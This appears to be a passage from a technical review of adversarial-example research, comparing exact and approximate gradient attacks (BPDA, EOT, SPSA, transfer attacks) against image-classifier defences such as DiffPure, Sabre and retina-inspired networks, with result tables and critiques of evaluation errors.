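| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected code | 48.05% |
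| Du and colleagues | Identity (BPDA) | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 41.76% |

Robust accuracy fell most when attackers moved from the adjoint method to the surrogate, which replaces the purifier on both the forward and backward passes. Replacing both worked badly for Athalye and colleagues, but this surrogate is a very good substitute because it is the same diffusion model with longer steps. Moving from the surrogate to the exact gradient changed robust accuracy much less. Kassis and colleagues compared the two in a stricter test, in which the defence purifies each image ten times and takes a majority vote. Robust accuracy was 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with the exact gradient.

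*Keep It Real* (2025) trained an image-to-image network to imitate a diffusion purifier, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. The attack using this stand-in failed, probably because the network couldn't reproduce the large random differences between the purifier's outputs. But backpropagating through a weaker purifier with only nine steps worked, reducing worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 iterations in a test on only 64 images.

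Lee and Kim found the same weakness in BPDA when they attacked other purifiers. GDMP, which uses the original image to guide each denoising step, had a robust accuracy of 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% with surrogate gradients. DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, had 47.18% under BPDA and 0% when they backpropagated through the defence.

New defences still rely on these approximations. *NADD* (2026) uses surrogate gradients and BPDA, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23% under BPDA across three norms. It runs BPDA for up to 200 steps to compensate for the approximate gradient. More steps help when the errors average out, as in the rounding example, but not when the gradient consistently points towards changes that the purifier removes. An attack with exact gradients could therefore result in much lower accuracy.

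### Errors in exact gradients

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the backward pass recreates the forward pass precisely. Kassis and colleagues found several places where earlier code did not recreate it precisely.

One error came from rounding. The purifier's software and the checkpointing code could store the time of each step in different number formats, and the tiny differences built up over the steps. For one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's normal settings, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself. Kassis and colleagues infer that the computed gradient was nearly perpendicular to the true one. The size of the error doesn't prove that, since two vectors of equal length also differ by this much when they are 60 degrees apart, but either angle would greatly weaken an attack.

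Another error affected guided purifiers such as GDMP. The input image influences their output through both the denoising steps and the guidance, but earlier code backpropagated only through the denoising steps. MimicDiffusion was a more extreme case because it starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was about 92.7% with one classifier. When the gradient included the guidance path, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications.

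*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack on diffusion purification. Its code combined a forward pass in short steps with a backward pass in longer ones. This resembles BPDA, since a coarser process replaces the real one on the backward pass. But the code applied derivatives meant for long steps to images from the short-step process, and the gradients were badly wrong.

These corrections may not explain all of the fall from 62.11% to 48.05% in the table, because Kassis and colleagues also averaged 128 draws per gradient, while earlier studies typically used 10 to 20. They also repeated a stricter test from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which counts an attack as successful if any of 20 purifications leads to an error. In that test, robust accuracy still fell from 56.25% to 30.86% with only 10 draws per gradient, so additional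 draws were not the main cause of that fall.

### Better gradients or better handling of randomness

Both lowered DiffPure's measured robustness, and some experiments separate their effects. Du and colleagues kept the handling of randomness the same and replaced BPDA with the exact gradient, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy by 44 percentage points. For another purifier, based on an energy model and 1,500 noisy steps, accuracy fell from 49.80% to 6.08%. Averaging over noise could not correct BPDA in either case, because it removes random errors but not the systematic error from using the identity as the purifier's gradient.

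Yuezhang and Wei instead kept the attack the same and changed what the attacker knew about the noise. With new noise at each purification, a CIFAR-10 classifier behind a diffusion purifier had 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% when PGD averaged over noise draws. When the defence used the same fixed noise during the attack and the test, accuracy under PGD fell to 23.7%. Fixing the noise also reduced ImageNet accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5% at 4/255.

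Yuezhang and Wei describe an attack on a randomised purifier as a kind of transfer attack, because the attacker computes gradients on some draws of noise and the defence uses a different one. Perturbations made for two different fixed draws had an average correlation of 0.08. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a given draw to 0.17, which is still low.

They use the term "gradient masking" for the robustness that disappears when the noise is fixed, but a defender can draw new noise for every image, and an attacker normally can't predict it. Athalye and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the distribution of the random values but not the values themselves. The 23.7% therefore measures how much protection the purifier gives without randomness, and understates the defence's robustness in normal use.

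Results also depend on how an evaluation counts errors. Kassis and colleagues tested both gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using 100 steps and ten purifications per image. An attack succeeds under the worst-case rule if any of the ten labels is wrong, and under the majority rule if the most common label is wrong. The middle row gives results from the *DiffHammer* code, which had no majority test.

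| Gradient | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (BPDA) | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Exact, earlier code | 36.91% | – | 31.05% | – |
| Exact, corrected code | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |

Correcting the gradient lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 16 or 33 points, depending on the rule, and changing the rule lowered it by 22 or 39 points, depending on the gradient. BPDA slightly outperformed the faulty "exact" gradients on both defences, though those results came from a different study with a different attack. Someone comparing the first two rows might conclude that DiffPure's exact gradient was a poor guide for the attack, when in fact the code had computed that gradient incorrectly.

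The worst-case rule suits systems that let an attacker submit the same image repeatedly, such as spam filters. But it also counts errors that the attack didn't cause. DiffPure's classifier got about 11% of unaltered images wrong after a single purification, and some others would fail at least once in ten attempts. Du and colleagues instead average the classifier's output over 50 purifications, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label may have succeeded only by chance. When they retested images from *DiffAttack* (2023), another attack on diffusion purifiers, robust accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that *DiffAttack* had reported.

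Better gradients therefore account for most of the fall from 70–86% to 40–50%. Most of the figures below 40% also depend on a stricter rule for counting errors or on noise that the attacker knows.

### Transfer attacks on DiffPure

A transfer attack avoids the purifier's gradient. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD and 23 other transfer attacks against DiffPure on 5,000 ImageNet images. PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 13.1% of the time, not far above the 8.3% error rate of DiffPure's classifier on unaltered images. The two most successful attacks were one computed on an adversarially trained substitute (69.4%) and one that produced its perturbations with a trained generator (62.0%), and none of the others exceeded 38%.

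Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two successful attacks make broader, more meaningful changes, which the purifier's noise does not erase. A white-box attack from Kassis and colleagues, which spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, supports this explanation. It left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy, even with majority voting. However, the attack limits how different the image looks rather than the norm of the change, so the result isn't comparable with those at 8/255.

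Zhao and colleagues concluded that DiffPure gives a false sense of security. Their budget was 16/255, four times the 4/255 in DiffPure's own ImageNet tests, so their high success rates don't show that transfer attacks are stronger than white-box ones. At 4/255, an attack using Du and colleagues' exact gradient reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 defended by DiffPure from 77% to 22% on 100 images. Neither group ran both kinds of attack on DiffPure at the same budget.

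## Defences on which approximate attacks beat exact gradients

A model can keep a high accuracy under PGD because it is robust, meaning most images have no adversarial example within the budget, or because PGD failed to find some that exist. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as its error rate under the best possible attack minus its error rate under the attack used. A model that gets 25% of images wrong under PGD and would get 90% wrong under the best possible attack has an obscurity to PGD of 65 percentage points. If a stronger attack raises the error rate, the increase is a lower bound on the obscurity.

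Obscurity can come from a weak attack even when the model's gradients are good. One defence that Uesato and colleagues retested, the high-level guided denoiser, cleans each image with a neural network before classifying it. Its creators' "white-box" test was a transfer attack, computed on the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that attack, the model kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255. The denoiser is differentiable, so they then ran PGD with the exact gradient through both networks, and accuracy fell to 0%.

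Gradient masking is a different problem, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) defines as a local gradient direction that "does not usefully align" with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Taking more steps along the exact gradient then helps little, but an attack that uses a different gradient, or none, may succeed.

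### Slopes over a finite distance

The exact gradient describes the loss in an infinitely small neighbourhood of the image, but the attacker may move every pixel by up to ε. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by

3δ + 0.005 · sin(2000δ).

Suppose a perturbation δ changes the loss by 3δ + 0.005 · sin(2000δ). Over a budget of 0.031, the first term raises the loss by 0.093, while the second adds a ripple no higher than 0.005 that repeats about every 0.003. The ripple hardly affects the loss, but it makes the slope, 3 + 10 · cos(2000δ), vary between −7 and 13. At about 40% of points the slope is negative, so the exact gradient has the wrong sign. An attacker who instead estimates the slope from the losses at δ − 0.01 and δ + 0.01 always gets a value between 2.5 and 3.5.

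NES and SPSA estimate gradients by moving the image a step of size h forwards and backwards along random directions and comparing the losses. When h is tiny, this estimates the exact gradient, but when h is comparable to the perturbation budget, it estimates the gradient of a blurred loss, which lacks bumps much narrower than h. Uesato and colleagues similarly note that exact gradients are optimal for an infinitesimal region, whereas gradient-free methods measure the effect of finite changes. Attackers can also avoid the bumps with far fewer evaluations by replacing a jagged layer with a smooth approximation or by using the gradient of a similar but smoother model.

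Gradient alignment doesn't predict how well an attack will work on these defences, because the exact gradient is misleading. But on a smooth model, blurring the loss only adds sampling noise and removes real detail. This is consistent with the earlier result that SPSA did slightly worse than PGD on an adversarially trained network.

### The three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training. Adversarial training with a single-step attack such as FGSM can have this effect. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they distinguish three kinds:

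- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or its arithmetic is numerically unstable. BPDA is the usual remedy.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices. The remedy is to average over those choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations, in which backpropagation multiplies many derivatives together. Athalye and colleagues propose a change of variables, x = h(z), where h produces only images that the long computation would leave unchanged. The attacker can then search over z and omit that computation from the gradient.

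In "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

### Saturated outputs

Defensive distillation masks gradients through the model's final step, which converts raw scores into probabilities. The defence divides the scores by a temperature, T, before this conversion. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and uses the second at T = 1. In early tests, this cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%.

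Suppose a two-class network trained at softmax temperature T = 50 scores the true class 150 higher than the other class before the softmax. During training, the softmax divides this difference by 50 to get 3, so the true class has a probability of 0.95. At T = 1 the difference stays at 150, and the other class has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

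Changing the temperature does not change which class scores highest, so it does not affect an attack that uses only labels. Brendel and colleagues ran the boundary attack on distilled networks and measured the perturbations as before, by their median squared length per pixel value.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
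| Boundary | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

After square roots are taken, distillation made the necessary perturbation about 8% longer on MNIST and 52% longer on CIFAR-10. Even with the 52% increase, the perturbation averages less than one intensity level per value. An attacker can also use exact gradients and regain a success rate of almost 100% by differentiating the raw scores instead of the cross-entropy, because distillation hides only the gradient of the cross-entropy.

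In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found similar problems in two of the thirteen defences they defeated. One produced a top score near 0 and other scores near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant, the usual fix when attacking distillation, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The defence classifies an image by finding the class centre nearest to its internal features, so Tramèr and colleagues minimised the distance to another class's centre instead of using cross-entropy, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. The other defence combined several networks through a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms. They removed the unnecessary operations, switched to a margin loss, and tried every wrong class from several starting points, which reduced accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%.

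Saturation still misleads evaluators. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that every iterative attack using cross-entropy suffered from gradient masking on ResNet-20 networks that read ballots. In one configuration, accuracy stayed at 16% even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. In another, a single FGSM step reduced accuracy to 0% at that budget, but the iterative attacks did not.

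### Layers that jump

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds six of the ten thresholds. A value of 0.69 has the same code, but 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The code's derivative is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where it does not exist.

The defence's creators could not run ordinary PGD, so they designed a white-box attack that searches over the codes and also used it for adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a ramp for each threshold. The ramp is zero below the threshold and rises steadily with the pixel value above it.

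| Attack on thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| The creators' white-box attack | 50% | 80% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained model | – | 67% |
| BPDA | 0% | 30% |

The transfer attack used no information about the encoding but still did better than the creators' white-box attack. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so the encoding made adversarial training less effective. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

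JPEG compression also involves rounding. Uesato and colleagues attacked a JPEG-protected ImageNet classifier with perturbations of up to 2/255. Its accuracy was 15% under a transfer attack and 0% under SPSA, which does not need the derivative of the rounding.

The choice of stand-in can decide whether an attack works. Units in a spiking neural network either fire or stay silent, so training already uses a smooth stand-in for this step in the backward pass. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training stand-in for the attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Its evaluation tries several stand-ins on each image until one succeeds.

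### k-winners-take-all

A k-winners-take-all layer passes on its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. In the networks that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, k was a tenth of the layer's outputs. A very small change to the image can alter which outputs are in the top tenth, which makes the class scores jump. The defence is designed this way to make the gradient useless.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the true class's lead over the runner-up as the input moved in a random direction. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped, and levelled off again while the input changed by only 0.1%. The budget of 8/255 is about 3%, roughly thirty times that change. The exact gradient describes only the plateau around the image. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

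They then estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 and followed that estimate for 100 steps.

| CIFAR-10 network with k-winners-take-all | Accuracy its creators reported | Accuracy under the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

This took about two million evaluations per image, more than the boundary attack needed on ResNet-50. As with thermometer encoding, the defence undermined adversarial training, which alone would have kept nearly half the accuracy.

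The printed formula for the method averages exact gradients at the random points, but the text refers to finite differences. These are not equivalent on a surface with jumps. The exact slope of a staircase is zero on every tread, so the average is also zero, while comparing the heights of two distant treads gives the overall slope. The attack probably used finite differences, which also fit the formula's scaling factor better.

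The defence's creators had tested a transfer attack from an independently trained copy of the network and called it the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reply that two networks with the same architecture can still differ greatly internally. They estimate that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can seldom disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

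### Randomised defences

If a defence applies a random transformation t to each image, the exact gradient for one draw of t may not suit the draw that the defence uses on the finished image. EOT, which averages gradients over many draws, raises the average loss instead. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))],

where E is the average over t.

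Suppose a pixel's slope is +5 in 40% of draws and −2 in the rest. The average slope is 0.8, so brightening the pixel raises the average loss, but a single draw has the wrong sign 60% of the time. The average of ten draws has the wrong sign about 17% of the time, and the average of a hundred about 1% of the time.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero. Its creators tested it only against single-step gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They also had to correct gradients that exploded because the defence divided by numbers very close to zero.

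Another defence resizes each ImageNet photograph from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels across. That allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The creators' strongest attack optimised the image against a fixed set of 21 combinations and left accuracy at 32.8%, because the perturbation fitted those 21 too closely. They considered a larger attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step and reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Uesato and colleagues used the same approach at the smaller budget of 2/255 and reduced accuracy from 36% to 1%.

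### Long computations

PixelDefend, the purifier from the previous section, runs a long optimisation through which gradients can vanish. In the replication by Uesato and colleagues, it kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against transferred FGSM images at 8/255. SPSA reduced this to 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA. The two groups used somewhat different versions of PixelDefend, but such similar results from different attacks suggest that it had little real robustness. Uesato and colleagues add that SPSA took a lot of computation, so a longer attack might have found more errors.

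PGD's step size does not depend on the gradient's overall length, so a small gradient does not in itself weaken the attack. The attack weakens when rounding turns gradient entries into zeros or introduces errors larger than the entries, or when a long computation preserves the influence of only some pixels.

In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) studied a system that fits a small neural network to each image, so that the network reproduces each pixel's value from its position, and then classifies the image from the fitted parameters alone. The fitting is a long computation, and the exact gradient runs back through every step of it. They compared this gradient with three approximations. The first starts from the fit to the unaltered image and runs only a few further steps. The second runs all the steps but cuts the backward pass into short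 segments. The third, implicit differentiation, computes the gradient as if the fitting had fully converged.

| Accuracy at 32/256 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.6% | 89.1% |
| Exact gradient | 80.3% | 48.0% |
| A few fitting steps | 70.4% | 37.0% |
| Segmented backward pass | 69.8% | 34.1% |
| Implicit differentiation | 91.9% | 69.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.0% | 5.0% |

Shor and colleagues attribute the exact gradient's poor result to vanishing gradients. Implicit differentiation did even worse, because it assumes that the fitting has converged, and the real fitting stops before then. An approximate gradient therefore doesn't always work better than the exact one.

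The exact gradient's disadvantage also depended on the budget. At 4/256, the segmented attack beat it by only 1.0 percentage point on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 10.5 and 13.9 points at 32/256. This is consistent with the exact gradient being a good guide close to the input and a poor one farther away, but gaps between attacks also tend to be small when neither does much damage.

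### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that combines several of these difficulties. The model makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and stacks the copies as its input. Separate classifiers score the classes using the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. It then uses the third-highest result for each class as the final score.

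The paper claimed robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It also showed that attacks on the model produce changes people can interpret. For example, an attack that starts from a plain grey image and targets "cat" produces features of a cat. This suggested that the gradients were sound, since attacks on adversarially trained models often produce interpretable changes too.

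Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes. Switching off the randomness removed most of them, and averaging the loss over the randomness left only small spikes. They also replaced the final layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation found these examples for only 60% of the images.

They then attacked 100 images per dataset at 8/255, adding one change at a time.

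| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and draws, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop came from the transfer attack, which made perturbations on a copy of the target model. The copy had the same weights but replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' scores. These perturbations raised the target's loss more than perturbations made on the target itself, probably because CrossMax takes each class's final score from one layer at a time. Its gradient therefore switches between layers as the image changes, while the average depends on all of them. Although the perturbations transfer from one model to another, the attack is not black-box, because building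 the copy requires the target's weights.

On CIFAR-100, running PGD for longer was slightly more effective than the transfer attack, so the original figures reflected weak attacks as well as masking. Zhang and colleagues also tried starting at three times the permitted budget and shrinking it during the attack, so that the early steps could pass over small bumps in the loss. This improved the attack by about one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs.

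The first version of this evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, reported near-zero accuracy because of a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the bug to how the attack measured its changes. The attack ran in rounds, and each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total perturbation reached about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after the full 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the results in the table come from the corrected attack. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

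Fort's own attack, with the correct limit, left a stronger version of the model with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, though that figure is preliminary. Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model, because they change what people see. At a lecture, the audience chose the same wrong labels as the model for two attacked images, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. But the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable, and the model's interpretable gradients had not made it robust.

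### Sabre

Sabre, a defence published in 2024, filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The Sabre paper reported that the best attack succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) defeated four successive versions of Sabre's code by changing about one line each time.

In the first version of Sabre, the filter was differentiable, but the evaluation code replaced its derivative with that of the identity function. This use of BPDA was unnecessary and made the attack much weaker. With the exact gradient, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and, at a budget of 0.3, on MNIST. Sabre's creators replied that they had used BPDA only to guarantee differentiability.

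Sabre's creators then added a step that rounds pixel values, with code intended to make the rounding differentiable. In effect, the code computes a staircase function minus a small multiple of the pixel value, so its output rises overall as the pixel brightens but slopes slightly downwards between jumps. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so even a tiny negative slope reverses the direction in which it changes the pixel. BPDA was now the appropriate attack, and it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though on a model that Carlini had to train because the creators had not released one. On MNIST, where the rounding turned every pixel fully black or white, the attack succeeded on only 21% of images. Black-and-white rounding without the rest of Sabre had been a stronger defence, with a published attack success rate of 13%.

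The third version rounded pixel values to eight levels without smoothing. This made the gradient zero, so PGD made no progress and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini computed the attack with the rounding left out, then tested it with the rounding restored, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The fourth version had no rounding, yet PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed the sign of the step size, so that the attack moved against the computed gradient, accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Carlini did not establish why the gradient pointed the wrong way, but suggested that retraining or a change in the filter's reconstruction network may be the cause.

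## A 2020 comparison of four attacks on retina-inspired networks

PGD had failed on so many defences that researchers began to test new ones with attacks that do not follow the exact gradient. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) compared PGD with three such attacks (a transfer attack, the boundary attack and BPDA) on two image classifiers modelled on primate vision. PGD was the most effective every time, so they concluded that the models do not mask their gradients. They may well be right, but the other three attacks were all much weaker than they could have been.

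The first version of the paper, by Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), appeared in June under a different form of the lead author's name. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published the final version later that year. It has the same comparisons and adds, at a reviewer's request, longer runs of PGD and the boundary attack.

### Two models of primate vision

The colour-sensitive cells in a primate's retina are densest at the fixation point, where the eye is looking, and become sparser farther from it. The retinal fixations model imitates this by resampling the photograph before a ResNet classifies it. It takes many samples near a chosen fixation point and few far away but keeps the image the same size, so the area around that point looks magnified and the rest looks squeezed.

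The cortical fixations model imitates the first visual area of the brain, where some neurons respond to a small patch of the scene and others to a larger patch around the same point. The model cuts out four squares centred on the fixation point, measuring 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels across. It blurs the three larger ones and shrinks them to 40 by 40 pixels. A separate branch of the network processes each square, and a final layer combines the results. The branches are small, so together they need about as much computation as one ordinary ResNet.

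Both models use random fixation points during training. During testing, they use the same five points for every image, one at the centre and four towards the corners, and average the raw class scores. Because the points are fixed, a model always gives the same output for the same image, and an attacker does not have to average gradients over random draws.

Averaging five views might improve robustness by itself, so Vuyyuru and colleagues compared the models with an ordinary ResNet and a "coarse fixations" model, which averages a ResNet's scores over five overlapping crops of the image.

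Most of the tests used ImageNet10, a set of ten ImageNet classes that the team picked by hand to look different from one another. The classes include the boa constrictor, Labrador retriever, giant panda and great white shark. Each image is 320 pixels across. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a test set of 500 images.

Both models transform the image before a network classifies it, as did several of the defences that had only hidden their gradients. Vuyyuru and colleagues therefore ran checks that Carlini and colleagues had recommended. *Supplementary Material for Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes most of these checks.

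### Accuracy under PGD

The table gives the models' accuracy on ImageNet10 without an attack and after 1,000 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, except that the cortical model's result at a budget of 0.001 used 500 steps.

| Model | No attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 89.4% | 78.4% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Coarse fixations | 91.2% | 80.8% | 15.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
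| Retinal fixations | 90.2% | 86.4% | 43.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Cortical fixations | 88.6% | 82.0% | 41.8% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

At a budget of 0.005, the two vision-inspired models were more than twice as accurate as the ordinary ResNet. The coarse fixations model was less accurate than the ResNet, so averaging five views does not explain the gain. But 0.005 is only about 1.3 intensity levels, a third of RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, and the gain almost disappeared at 0.02. On CIFAR-10, the models were also less robust than the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

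PGD seems to have worked properly. Vuyyuru and colleagues tested their code on that CIFAR-10 network and got the same accuracy as the original code to within one image in 10,000. On ImageNet10, increasing the steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. However, nearly all the runs started from the original image. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer noted the lack of random restarts but did not expect them to change the results much.

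The team also removed parts of each model to find the source of its robustness. Cropping the image and enlarging the crops evenly made a network less robust than the better of the two baselines, so the retinal model's gain probably comes from the uneven sampling. Vuyyuru and colleagues suggest that uneven sampling leads a network to rely on larger features, which small perturbations affect less. A version of the cortical model that received only the largest, most heavily shrunken square was more robust than the baselines but less robust than the full model. Another reviewer found it hard to learn much from the retinal result, because such a small change in the sampling had the opposite effect.

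A preliminary test with the Carlini–Wagner attack is much less informative. After 100 iterations, accuracy was 81.0% for the retinal model, 75.8% for the cortical model and 69.2% for the ordinary ResNet. This attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should fool an undefended ResNet on nearly every image. It clearly did not work properly on the ResNet, so the other two models' higher accuracies provide little evidence of robustness.

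### One step against five

Vuyyuru and colleagues compared FGSM, which takes a single step, with five steps of PGD. PGD's extra steps may not improve on FGSM if the loss is very jagged.

| Budget (ε) | Retinal, FGSM | Retinal, PGD | Cortical, FGSM | Cortical, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| 0.005 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 83.4% | 81.8% |
| 0.01 | 69.8% | 60.0% | 74.2% | 63.8% |
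| 0.02 | 54.0% | 23.6% | 63.6% | 34.4% |
| 0.05 | 37.8% | 1.4% | 44.0% | 9.8% |

These accuracies are much higher than those in the previous table because the attacks had the harder goal of removing the true class from the model's three highest-scoring classes. At ε = 0.02, five steps of PGD reduced the retinal model's top-three accuracy to 23.6%, while the longer attack in the previous table reduced its ordinary accuracy to 0.2%. FGSM and PGD had the same goal in this test, so the comparison between them is fair.

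PGD's lead is large at budgets of 0.01 and above, so the gradient was still useful after the first step. At 0.005, where the two models had their largest advantage over the ResNet, PGD leads by only five images out of 500 for the retinal model and eight for the cortical model. A test that counted any wrong label as a success would have been more informative at that budget.

### Transfer from an ordinary ResNet

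For the transfer attack, Vuyyuru and colleagues made adversarial examples on the ordinary ResNet with five steps of targeted PGD, each of size ε/3. The target was the next class in the list, such as "great white shark" for a giant panda, and they required a ResNet probability of at least 80% for the target. They then tested the images on the retinal and cortical models and compared the results with PGD run directly on each model.

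| Model and budget | Accuracy under direct PGD | Accuracy under transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal, ε = 0.005 | 56.1% | 93.3% |
| Cortical, ε = 0.005 | 54.9% | 88.7% |
| Retinal, ε = 0.5 | 0% | 18.1% |
| Cortical, ε = 0.5 | 0% | 26.2% |

The transfer and PGD columns come from different sets of images. The supplement gives the accuracies to six decimal places, which is enough to work out the fractions behind them. At 0.005, the transfer results are 182/195 and 173/195, while the PGD results are 97/173 and 95/173. The actual image counts could be twice as large, which would give the same fractions. At 0.5, the transfer results fit 81/447 and 117/447, and 447 is the number of test images that the ordinary ResNet classifies correctly.

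The supplement describes the transfer set as all the images that the ResNet classified correctly, which fits the larger budget but not the smaller one. The team may have kept only the images on which the attack fooled the ResNet, which would probably be all of them at a budget of 0.5 and only some at 0.005. The PGD set is harder to explain, because it should contain the images that both the ResNet and the model under attack classified correctly, and it would be a coincidence if that number were the same for both attacked models.

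The columns also seem to use different definitions of success. Direct PGD succeeded only if the model gave the target class a probability of at least 80%. The transfer column appears to report ordinary accuracy, so any wrong label counted as a success, including errors the model would have made without an attack. Both differences favour the transfer attack, so they cannot explain why PGD was more effective. When any error counted as a success for PGD, about 48% of the images that each model had originally classified correctly were still classified correctly after 20 steps at 0.005, which is lower than either PGD figure in the table.

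At 0.005, the transfer attack may have had almost no effect. The cortical model had 88.7% accuracy on the transferred images and 88.6% on the full test set without any attack. The retinal model's accuracy was higher on the transferred images (93.3%) than on the full test set (90.2%). The attack could still have caused a few errors, because the ResNet had classified all the original images correctly, so they may have been easier than average.

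At a perturbation limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle without using a model. A classifier would then give every image the same label and, with ten equally common classes, be right about 10% of the time. The transfer attack left the models with 18.1% and 26.2% accuracy, so it did less damage than plain grey images would have.

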